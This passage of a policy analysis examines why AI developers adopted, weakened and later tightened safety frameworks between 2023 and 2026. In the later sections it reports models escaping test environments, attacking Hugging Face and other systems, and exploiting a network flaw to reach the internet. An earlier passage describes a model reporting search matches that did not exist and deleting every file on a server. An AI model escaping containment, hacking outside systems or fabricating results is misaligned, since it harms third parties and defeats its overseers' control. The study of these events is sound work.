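The third premise is the weakest. One rival explanation is that Chinese models lagged behind and had fewer dangerous abilities to manage. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* put the lag at under three months by mid-2025, down from more than a year. Even with a lag of 18 months, Chinese developers would have reached the level of Anthropic's September 2023 models by March 2025. If that level of ability had been enough to prompt a framework, some Chinese frameworks should have appeared during 2025. By September 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic employees, judged that Z.ai's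 model had strong abilities of the kind Anthropic had announced in its own model five months earlier. A lag can therefore explain why Chinese companies had no frameworks in 2024, but not why they still had none in 2026.

Many Chinese developers also release their models' weights openly, which probably made them more reluctant to publish a framework. It may have had the same effect on Meta. But open release does not explain the whole gap, because Meta eventually published a framework, while ByteDance, which keeps its main models closed, has no known framework.

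A different disclosure culture is harder to dismiss. Chinese laboratories may regard safety testing as something to discuss with regulators and not with the public, and DeepSeek's undisclosed tests fit this explanation. General secrecy is not the reason, because the laboratories became much more open about their models as they gave them away (ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*). If the disclosure explanation is correct, Chinese companies could have internal rules similar to Western ones, and the comparison would reveal more about publication habits than about caution.

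The measures may also be biased, since METR built its checklist from three Western frameworks. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noted that Chinese rules on content labelling and incident reporting give companies there stronger accountability in some areas. A measure of whether companies must pass an official assessment before releasing a chatbot would probably put China ahead. But the bias affects scores for completeness more than the count of companies with published frameworks, because whether a company has published one doesn't depend on the checklist. It also doesn't excuse Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI for not publishing a framework, since they had promised to.

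These alternatives make the Chinese evidence weaker but not worthless. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Western pressure was a major cause of the Western frameworks. They might put the chance of finding no Chinese company frameworks at 90% if it was and 60% if it was not. These figures are rough judgements, not estimates from data. Finding none would then raise the probability that Western pressure was a major cause only to 60% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)). If several Chinese companies had published frameworks, it would have fallen to 20% (0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4)).

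## Other causes that could produce the same pattern

Comparing Western with Chinese developers cannot isolate the effect of public pressure, because the two groups differ in too many other ways. The six Western companies are more alike, but they also differed in ways other than their exposure to public pressure. Some had much more capable models than others, and some had founders who worried more about catastrophe. Meta gave its models away, and several companies had help from the people who devised safety frameworks.

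### Capability

A company with one of the best models attracts attention. It also has the most reason to prepare for dangerous abilities, since its next model may well be the first to have them. The attention and the reason to prepare are closely linked. For example, an official said the companies at the White House meeting of May 2023 were invited because they led the field.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, allow a rough comparison, because most developers reported them for new models in 2023 and 2024. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model when it published its framework, scored a little over 78%. The table shows when each company announced its first model to score at least 78%, by its own figures, and how long the company then took to publish a framework. No published study has made this comparison or calculated the correlations that follow.

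| Company | First model at 78% or more | Announced | First framework | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | December 2023 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | PaLM 2 | May 2023 | May 2024 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | July 2023 | September 2023 | 2 |
| xAI | Grok-1.5 | March 2024 | February 2025 | 11 |
| Meta | Llama 3 | April 2024 | February 2025 | 10 |
| Amazon | Nova Pro | December 2024 | February 2025 | 2 |

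The three companies that reached this level in 2023 are the three early adopters, and neither ranking of pressure separates early from late adopters as cleanly. The order in which the six companies reached this level has a rank correlation of 0.76 with the order of adoption, close to the 0.83 for political pressure. Capability also explains why Google DeepMind published nine months before Meta, which pressure does not, since the two tied for political attention. Google reached the level eleven months before Meta and then took slightly longer than Meta to publish.

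Capability and political pressure have a correlation of 0.81. OpenAI ranks first on both and Amazon last, so most of the companies that fit one explanation also fit the other. MMLU is also a crude measure of capability, because it tests general knowledge rather than the ability to help with a weapon, and the companies did not all run the test the same way.

If capability alone led companies to publish safety frameworks, they should all have waited about as long after reaching the same capability level, but the waits range from two to twelve months. xAI, Meta and Amazon reached that level over nine months and then published in the same month, when the Seoul promise was due. Mistral announced a model that scored above 78% in February 2024 and still had no framework at the end of 2025. Naver and Magic published in 2024 although neither was competing to build the best general-purpose model.

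The leading models of 2023 also lacked the abilities that the frameworks guard against. ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, tested whether a model could keep itself running on a rented server, obtain money and make copies of itself. Its early website reported that even the most capable public models failed at fairly basic steps. *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (Barnes, 2023) describes one such failure, in which an OpenAI model had to improve the program that gave it access to a computer. The model searched a file, got a blank result, and then summarized matches that did not exist. In other tests it often deleted every file on the server. Having a strong model therefore gave a company a reason to write a framework only if someone there expected later models to be far more capable.

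### Staff conviction and the origin of the first framework

Founders and staff who expect AI models that could cause a catastrophe may write a framework without any outside demand. Their concern also brings their company more political attention, because politicians invite people who talk about catastrophe to hearings and forums. Anthropic is the main example, and the record of how its framework was developed shows how much of the work came before that attention.

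| Date | Step towards the first framework | Political attention |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recruits researchers to devise tests that companies could base commitments on | ChatGPT does not yet exist |
| Early 2023 | Beth Barnes, who runs the project, presents a plan for voluntary standards | Interest in ChatGPT grows quickly |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, which ARC has tested | An open letter calls for a pause |
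| May 2023 | Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC publish a joint paper on testing for extreme risks | White House meeting and Altman's testimony |
| About June to September 2023 | Anthropic drafts its policy | White House commitments |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy | Britain is preparing the Bletchley summit |
| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals publishes a general proposal for such policies | The same |

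The basic rule in safety frameworks predates ChatGPT. When ARC advertised for researchers in 2022, it gave an example of a commitment in which a company whose model reached a certain capability level would not train a larger one until it had reached a certain level of alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its developers intend. Barnes then proposed that her team write a good set of standards and have "some friendly labs" sign up to them before governments became heavily involved. The team would then ask policymakers to make the standards compulsory.

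ARC Evals worked with two companies at the time, Anthropic and OpenAI, and they became the first two to publish safety frameworks. ARC Evals was not yet sure that it would set standards. By May 2023, the idea of acting on test results had supporters in all three companies that later adopted frameworks early. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), the joint paper, argued that tests for dangerous abilities would become critical to responsible decisions about training, release and security.

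Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach, so public pressure cannot have produced the idea, but it may have persuaded Anthropic's leaders to adopt it. The idea had been available for most of a year before Anthropic began writing, and no company had acted on it in that time. Drafting seems to have begun within weeks of the White House meeting. But the advisers were still working out what to recommend, so even a company that was fully convinced in early 2023 would have had no model to follow.

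METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which ARC Evals published in September, describes such policies as a first step that safety-concerned companies could take themselves, not as something designed for policymakers. This description is only weak evidence against public pressure as the cause, because the team revised the paragraph a month later, after readers worried that it offered voluntary policies as a good substitute for regulation. Barnes's talk is better evidence of the original plan because she gave it before that dispute. In it, she said she wanted governments to take over the standards eventually.

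Holden Karnofsky, who advised the team and later joined Anthropic, gives a similar account. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls hoping that voluntary practices would become a minimum for regulation if political will was strong. If it was weak, they might be the best anyone could get. People with that view had a reason to promote frameworks whatever politicians did. But Karnofsky also expected the policies to work partly because a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had set itself, which depends on outsiders paying attention.

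The same advisers may also have influenced the politicians. According to METR, by 26 September 2023 a California state senator had discussed responsible scaling in a press release, and Michelle Donelan had discussed it in a speech. ARC Evals had by then been consulting "several parties" about it. If Donelan's officials took the idea from ARC Evals, its campaign is a confounder, because it increased both the demand for frameworks and the supply of them. A company that answered the British request would then have been responding to both the pressure and the advisers.

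Anthropic's conduct is better evidence than its statements that it adopted its policy out of conviction. Amodei told the Bletchley summit that the policy was a formal directive of the company's board, and that the security, misuse and research teams had needed to hire many more people to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next level in time. A company that only wanted to calm politicians could have spent much less. *RSPs are pauses done right* mentions in its declaration of interests that one person who helped draft the policy had worked at MIRI for three years before joining Anthropic, which suggests that at least one drafter was worried about catastrophe long before senators were.

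Conviction explains better than media attention why a company that newspapers hardly mentioned published first, but it explains Meta and xAI much less well. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly ridiculed the fear that AI would wipe out humanity, yet Meta's framework has all nine elements on METR's checklist. Although Musk had warned of that danger for years, xAI's framework is the least complete of the six. A founder's beliefs may matter only if he also hires people to act on them, but this is harder to test, because outsiders can more easily find out what Musk said than whom he hired to write policy.

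### Open release of model weights

A company cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, so a promise to hold back dangerous models could force it to give up the whole product. A company that sells access can instead add filters and keep selling.

The original design of safety frameworks also made them easier for some companies to adopt than others. In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, gave an example about biological weapons in which it proposed that a developer protect the model's weights from theft and restrict how customers used the model. Both measures suited Anthropic and OpenAI, which ARC Evals was working with, much better than they suited Meta, which released its model weights publicly.

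Open release also exposes a company to more pressure, at least in Meta's case, since the spread of LLaMA's weights led to the senators' letter. But it makes the company more reluctant to give in, which could hide a real effect of pressure. If Meta had kept its models closed and still received the same letter, it might have adopted a framework in 2023.

Amazon is a useful comparison because it mostly keeps its weights private. If open release delayed Meta, Amazon should have published earlier, or at least promised more. It published in the same month and promised less. In the texts that METR compares, Meta commits to "stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk, while Amazon sets no conditions for halting development, even though it has less to lose from such a promise.

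Meta's promise may restrict the company less than it appears to. Meta defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios. If another company's model or some other tool already made the scenario possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it and release the weights. A developer of open models would want a narrow condition like this, and it lets Meta make a firm promise that will seldom apply.

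Amazon's late adoption doesn't rule out an effect of open release on Meta, because Amazon faced much less pressure. Strong pressure on a company that finds a framework hard to adopt, as at Meta, can lead to the same publication date as weak pressure on a company that finds one easier to adopt, as at Amazon. The comparison shows only that keeping weights private did not by itself lead a company to publish early. Comparing Meta with Chinese developers of open models doesn't settle the question either, because they also face different pressure from Meta.

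### Imitation and outside help

Adopting a safety framework is easier when a company can copy a rival's or get help with its own. Companies exposed to public pressure have more opportunity to do both, because they meet one another at summits and are the companies advisers most want to reach.

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious channel through which companies could have copied each other's frameworks, but membership did little to speed up adoption. Its founders, Microsoft and the three early adopters, announced it on 26 July 2023, and one of its aims was to identify good safety practices. Stelling and colleagues list it as one of three organisations that have since analysed what existing frameworks have in common. Microsoft, though a founder, did not publish a framework until February 2025. Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, published theirs in the same month as Microsoft, and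 so did xAI, which had not joined.

The Forum was probably not independent of pressure either. Its founders announced it five days after the companies made their promises to the White House. If political pressure led to the Forum, and the Forum then spread frameworks, imitation would be one of the ways pressure worked. Comparing only companies with the same Forum membership status would then remove part of the effect a researcher was trying to measure.

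Outside advisers left clearer traces. In September 2023 METR listed five things a good policy should cover:

- *limits*, or the observations that would show that further scaling is unsafe;
- *protections*, or the safeguards that current models need;
- *evaluation*, or how the company will catch early warning signs;
- *response*, or whether it is prepared to pause;
- *accountability*, or how others can check that it keeps its word.

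The team offered sample language for each, and simpler guidance for developers not at the frontier. It also thought it realistic that more than one company would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and OpenAI published its beta framework in December. The team worked with OpenAI, so it may have known about the framework in advance.

Magic is the best example of this influence. Public pressure explains very little about its policy, because the company had few employees and little press coverage, and it published the policy months before it signed the Seoul commitments. A ready-made proposal from respected specialists explains a good deal, since one of the four threats in the policy is "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", the term ARC Evals had used for a model that gathers resources and copies itself.

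Some of the help came too late for the twelve companies on METR's list, which had all published their frameworks by March 2025. METR (2025) released a complete example framework with gaps for a company to fill in, which anyone may copy without permission, but it dates from August 2025 and drew mainly on the European Code of Practice. Even an older version was based on that code's third draft, which came out in March 2025. However, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) appeared about five months before the Paris deadline, so the late companies could have used its criteria as a guide to what outsiders expected.

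Imitation and advice cannot explain why some late frameworks left out so much. When xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA wrote theirs, at least three complete examples and METR's summary of the common elements were free to read, so a company that wanted a complete framework could easily have written one.

### G42

G42 is the most useful case for separating the effect of outside help from that of media exposure. Western newspapers wrote little about the safety of its models. Yet its framework has all nine of METR's elements, and only Anthropic's and OpenAI's score higher in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues.

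G42 describes the framework as a collaboration with SaferAI and METR. In its press release, G42 also promised internal audits, a yearly external review and a public transparency report. These are mostly governance measures, which experienced advisers can supply even if a company has few safety researchers. G42 also announced thresholds for biological threats, cybersecurity and autonomous decision-making in the release, but the list of dangerous abilities that METR quotes from the framework includes only biological threats and cyberattacks. The framework describes that list as an initial one.

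Both assessors had helped G42, so its exact rank is unreliable. Still, with the right help, a company that is not at the frontier and gets little press coverage can produce a more complete document than Amazon or xAI did. A company therefore doesn't need media attention to produce a fairly complete framework.

However, G42 was under a different kind of political pressure. It needed advanced American chips, which it could import only with Washington's permission, and in January 2024 the chair of a House committee on China asked the US government to investigate its ties to China. In April 2024 Microsoft invested 1.5 billion dollars in G42 under an agreement that the American and Emirati governments supported. G42 signed the Seoul commitments the following month. American officials worried that chips and models in Abu Dhabi might end up in China, and a published policy on securing model weights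 addresses part of that worry.

If G42's dependence on American chips counts as exposure to pressure, its adoption of a framework supports the pressure explanation, although the pressure came through export permits and a business partner instead of hearings and news coverage. If it doesn't, G42 counts against the explanation. The Technology Innovation Institute, the other Emirati signatory, also used American chips and signed the same promise on the same day, but it published no framework, which suggests that dependence was not enough. The difference may lie in G42's advisers, its partnership with Microsoft, or the fact that G42 is a company and the institute is a state-funded laboratory.

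### Which causes the companies can separate

The matrix compares each explanation with what seven companies did. "Yes" means the explanation predicts both when the company published its framework and roughly how complete the framework was. "Partly" means it predicts one of the two or needs an extra assumption. These ratings are judgements, and some could reasonably be different.

| Explanation | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Amazon | xAI | G42 |
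|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political pressure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Capability | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Staff conviction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Closed weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear | No |
| Imitation and outside help | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind fit every explanation, so neither company helps show which one is right. Statistics cannot show this either, because there are too few companies. A regression, the usual method for separating several causes, estimates one number for each cause plus a starting value, so five causes require six numbers. With only six Western companies, the regression would normally fit their adoption dates perfectly even if none of the causes had any effect.

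Political pressure and staff conviction are the hardest two explanations to separate. Among the six Western companies, they predict different behavior only for xAI, and that case depends on how much Musk's public warnings reveal about his company. A company whose leaders cared little about catastrophe but faced strong political pressure would help separate them. Meta comes closest, and its framework was late but fairly thorough.

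Political pressure and capability predict different timing for Anthropic's and Meta's safety frameworks. Anthropic published before two rivals that had reached the same level of capability earlier, which fits political pressure slightly better. Meta and Google DeepMind took about the same time to publish after reaching that level, which fits capability. With only one company supporting each explanation, the evidence is not enough to decide between them.

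The effects of conviction and outside help cannot be separated at Anthropic, because ARC Evals supplied the idea and Anthropic's leaders were unusually ready to accept it. OpenAI had the same advisers and published three months later, so the advice may have been enough to persuade a company that was only moderately willing. At Meta, the effect of pressure is hard to separate from that of releasing models openly, which increased the pressure but also gave the company more to lose by giving in.

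Keeping model weights closed is the weakest of the five as a general explanation. Amazon kept its weights private but still published its framework late, and G42 wrote one of the more complete frameworks even though it had released the weights of its Arabic language model Jais in 2023.

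## What happened when pressure fell and law arrived

If public pressure kept the safety frameworks in place, companies should have loosened them once politicians lost interest in severe risks, and the companies that had needed the most pushing should have loosened them most. American federal pressure fell in January 2025, so a researcher can check this by comparing each company's framework before and after that date. The period for comparison is short, though, because California made frameworks compulsory for large developers a year later, and politicians returned to the subject in the summer of 2026 after AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers.

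### The easing of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days later he signed an order that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. In February Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". In June the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, dropping the word "safety".

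State politicians kept up the pressure. In early 2025 Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 53, a successor to his SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed. That July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Companies therefore still faced pressure from the states after federal pressure eased, so any effect of the easing should be smaller than the change of tone in Washington suggests.

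### Three frameworks published after the easing

Meta, Amazon and xAI published their first frameworks in February 2025, weeks after Trump took office. Public pressure does not easily explain this timing, because all three had resisted or ignored stronger pressure for more than a year. Drafting time does not easily explain it either. Anthropic had needed about three months to write its policy, and Trump had been elected about three months before these frameworks appeared, so the late companies probably did much of their writing knowing that a friendlier government was coming.

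The best explanation for the month is the promise the three companies had made at Seoul, which fell due at the Paris summit. On this view, the pressure of May 2024 still had an effect because it had produced an obligation with a deadline that anyone could check. Public pressure can then still explain what the companies did, but only if they respond to their earlier promises rather than to the current political mood.

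The ease of writing a framework must also have played a part. Mistral and IBM missed the same deadline without much trouble, so the penalty for breaking the promise was small. Companies that kept it anyway presumably found it easy to keep, and xAI's draft, which used example numbers and postponed its thresholds, was about as easy to produce as a framework can be. Ease alone doesn't explain the date, since a framework was just as easy to write in 2024.

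European law was probably a supporting reason at most for the three companies to publish their frameworks. They could see the rules coming, because the first draft of the EU's Code of Practice, released in November 2024, already called for developers of the most capable models to have a safety framework. But the legal duties did not begin until August 2025, and a company concerned mainly with EU law had good reason to wait for the final text. Mistral, which had more to fear from European regulators than any of the three, published nothing.

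### How the wording changed

Four companies had promised in their early frameworks to halt something if their safeguards fell short. All four later changed those promises.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: release a model only if its risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | April 2025: if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements |
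| Google DeepMind | May 2024: "put on hold further deployment or development", or add protocols, if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready | February 2025: its use of the safeguards "may depend" on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Anthropic | September 2023: "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models whenever it cannot meet its own safety procedures | February 2026: delay development only while it has a significant lead over competitors |
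| Meta | February 2025: "stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk | April 2026: more detail on threats, but a weaker promise to halt, in the judgement of outside reviewers |

OpenAI's 2023 text had no clause about rivals, so a competitor's recklessness could not lower the company's own standard.

Google DeepMind's change came earliest, on 4 February 2025, only fifteen days after Trump's inauguration, so it is a poor example of a response to the easing of pressure. The company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, saying they would protect society only if every relevant developer used them. Its later revisions added subjects instead of removing them. The September 2025 version covered models that manipulate people and models that resist their operators' control.

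Of the three early adopters, Anthropic held out longest but then changed its policy the most. It had already narrowed one requirement in May 2025, shortly before its next security level took effect, so that the level no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, version 3 of the policy replaced the general pledge to pause with regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals with target dates.

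One of these goals was for Anthropic to find weaknesses in its filters against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who had searched for them for rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company built an automated system for this and met the goal in October, almost three months early. This work is substantive and more specific than much of the old policy. But unlike a pledge to pause, a goal doesn't commit a company to stop if its attempt fails, and Anthropic can revise its goals as long as it records the change.

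In its newer framework, Meta gave more detail on how it identifies risks and added provisions on loss of control. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute welcomed both changes but complained that Meta had narrowed the range of risks the framework covers.

### The finding of July 2026 and the companies' reasons

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause on their own. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, which is a reason to treat its grades with caution. Those views matter less for the finding about pledges, because anyone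 can compare the published wording of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and reach the same conclusion.

Three of the companies gave similar reasons based on competition. They argued that if one developer stops and the others carry on, dangerous models will still appear, and less careful companies may build them. The reviewers object that every company can then cite the others as justification. Once four frameworks contain exceptions that depend on what rivals do, one company lowering its standards allows the rest to do the same.

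Anthropic also gave political reasons. When it announced version 3, it complained that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It thought some of its stricter requirements were close to impossible for one company to meet alone. This is the nearest any company has come to attributing a weaker framework to weaker political pressure. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would become a model for laws that also bound its competitors, and without such laws, pausing alone looked more damaging to the company and less useful. It did not say that it was relaxing its framework because it faced less scrutiny. Pressure may therefore support a framework by restraining a company's rivals as well as by threatening the company itself.

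The same argument shaped what the companies were willing to promise instead. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause, but none offered to go first. As the Future of Life Institute observes, each made this conditional on many well-funded companies, including Chinese ones, stopping together on terms outsiders could verify.

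### Whether the retreat matches the pressure

Promises weakened after federal pressure fell, which fits the first half of the prediction. The second half, that the companies under the most pressure would retreat most, is much harder to judge. Amazon and xAI, which had faced the least political pressure, had set no conditions for halting development, so they had no such pledge to weaken. Comparing which companies weakened a pledge is therefore bound to make those that faced more pressure look less steadfast.

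The order in which the other four companies retreated doesn't help either. By the dates in the table, Google DeepMind retreated first, then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The rank correlation between that order and the political ranking is about 0.1, which means almost no relationship. Dating Google DeepMind's retreat from the April 2026 text, which the institute's reviewers graded, ties it with Meta and raises the correlation to exactly 1. No published study has calculated these figures, and a result that depends so heavily on one date can't support any explanation.

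The promises also became harder to keep over the same period. In 2023 a pledge to halt at a dangerous level of ability applied to models that did not yet exist. By 2026 the companies could no longer rule out that their models had reached such levels, so keeping the pledge might have meant holding back a product that customers were waiting for. Anthropic narrowed its security requirement just before it had to meet it, which looks more like a response to this difficulty than to a speech in Paris. Both falling pressure and the growing difficulty of keeping the promises would lead us to expect weaker pledges in 2025 and 2026, and we cannot tell from the companies' texts how much each contributed.

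One detail slightly favours the pressure explanation. OpenAI, the best example of a company that adopted a framework under pressure, added its exception three months after pressure began to ease. Anthropic, where staff conviction had probably mattered more, kept its general pledge for thirteen months. With only two companies, the difference is only suggestive.

### What the laws require

While the companies were weakening some of their promises, legislators in Europe and the United States turned others into duties.

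| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations in training | For the framework duty, developers with a model above 10²⁶ calculations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Large developers, on terms close to California's |
| Framework | Code signatories write one and send it to the EU's AI Office; they publish a summary where necessary | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | Publish it and follow it |
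| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Starts | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

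The Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign must still satisfy regulators by other means that it complies with the European act behind the Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which commits signatories to a framework. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act.

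California's legislators left most of the content of safety frameworks to the companies. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes the approach as trusting developers to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The report notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, and treats how detailed a framework should be as a question California still has to settle.

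SB 53 lets a developer make almost any change to its framework that it can explain, including lowering its standards. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. Anthropic dropped its general pause pledge less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

The law may even have encouraged vaguer promises, since breaking one used to risk only embarrassment and can now lead to a fine. Anthropic and OpenAI have partly avoided this problem by writing separate compliance documents for California, which keep their main policies apart from the text that regulators enforce. Anthropic published its document in December 2025, before OpenAI wrote its own. Fear of SB 53 can't explain the earliest retreats, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI had added their exceptions months before the legislature passed it.

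### Why later publication no longer counts as voluntary

Since 1 January 2026, a large developer that publishes a framework may simply be obeying Californian law. Some earlier documents may likewise have been responses to European law. xAI signed the European safety chapter on 31 July 2025, the relevant duties began on 2 August, and its final framework is dated 20 August. If that version counts as xAI's first real framework, xAI may have adopted one because of European law.

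A framework's completeness has become just as hard to interpret. American developers published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but in the same months reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found weaker pledges to pause. The documents seem to have grown longer because the law requires companies to describe their tests, security and chain of command. It does not require them to promise to stop at a particular level of danger. As with xAI's final framework, a checklist of elements would show an improvement even though the pledges had weakened.

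Mistral signed the European Code but still had no published framework in June 2026. This isn't necessarily a breach, because the Code requires developers of the most capable models to send their frameworks to the AI Office, but to publish a summary only where that helps reduce the risk. Mistral could therefore have submitted a full framework and still be counted as a company without one.

Voluntary conduct still exists, but researchers now have to look for it in what companies do beyond their legal duties. Examples include delaying a profitable model, making a promise stricter than the statute, and giving outsiders access that no regulator requires.

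### Renewed pressure after the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models under test had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Free Press Journal. Attention to dangerous AI became intense again, and this time politicians could cite actual incidents.

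This rise in pressure should test the opposite case from the earlier easing. If pressure drives commitments, companies should have strengthened theirs in the following months. OpenAI and Anthropic did, but the incidents also gave both companies direct evidence that their safeguards were inadequate. A developer whose models had attacked another business would have had a reason to act even without pressure from senators.

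In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. It told reporters at the time that its new measures were not solely a response to Hugging Face but part of a wider tightening as its models improved, according to Free Press Journal. OpenAI would probably prefer that explanation, but the hacking skills of its Astra model make it plausible. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to cross the "Critical" threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards.

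That same August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the story is right, OpenAI was cutting back on this work in the same month its agents attacked Hugging Face. That would make pressure after the incident a more likely reason for what followed.

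On 20 September a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited internet access. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for eleven days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. The company was still working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds that the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

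These measures go further than anything in the 2025 framework, which mostly governed what happened once a model had reached a threshold. They also suggest that the framework determined little of OpenAI's response, since the company halted training because of an escape, which its list of capability thresholds did not cover, and worked out many of the rules afterwards.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The accord has four layers, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

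- controls that monitor a model during training and use, including against unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

None of the layers is a capability threshold or a condition for halting, and the accord names no common auditor or testing method. It fits on one page, and Trump called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm thought the White House had moved towards lighter regulation just as calls for stricter rules were growing. A company could therefore have signed to satisfy its critics, or because a voluntary accord was the best available protection against a law.

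Five of the six Western companies in the main comparison signed. Amazon, which had faced the least political pressure, did not. This is only weak evidence that pressure mattered, because a company picked at random would be Amazon one time in six, and the White House may not have invited Amazon to sign.

Some signatories have to change much more than others to meet the accord. The Future of Life Institute had found a few months earlier that xAI had no advisory, audit or oversight body, that Google DeepMind had no audit of its framework and that Meta gave its board no power over releases. Whether xAI appoints an auditor and a board committee will be a better test of the accord than anything Anthropic does, because Anthropic had committed to outside evaluators earlier in September.

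OpenAI was quick to show progress. In November it gave four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to unreleased models and internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* interprets the announcement as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act. OpenAI said only that the work would "also support" its commitments under the accord. It had used almost the same wording in 2023, when it described its first framework as one more way of meeting its promises to the White House.

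The announcement also came in the same week that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of 80 known incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit, filed on 16 November, alleged a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta's office accused the company of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Both grounds are far broader than SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. Anything OpenAI does about containment after that week is hard to treat as voluntary, because its lawyers have a strong interest in showing improvement.

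### Anthropic's delays and the call for common limits

Anthropic's conduct in the autumn is harder to explain by pressure alone. In October it planned a policy on the pace of AI development, which it intends to finish by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In late November it paused the general release of new advanced models. It also delayed early training of its next model by six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. The accord required none of this. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, so it accepted these delays soon after investors had bought its shares expecting growth.

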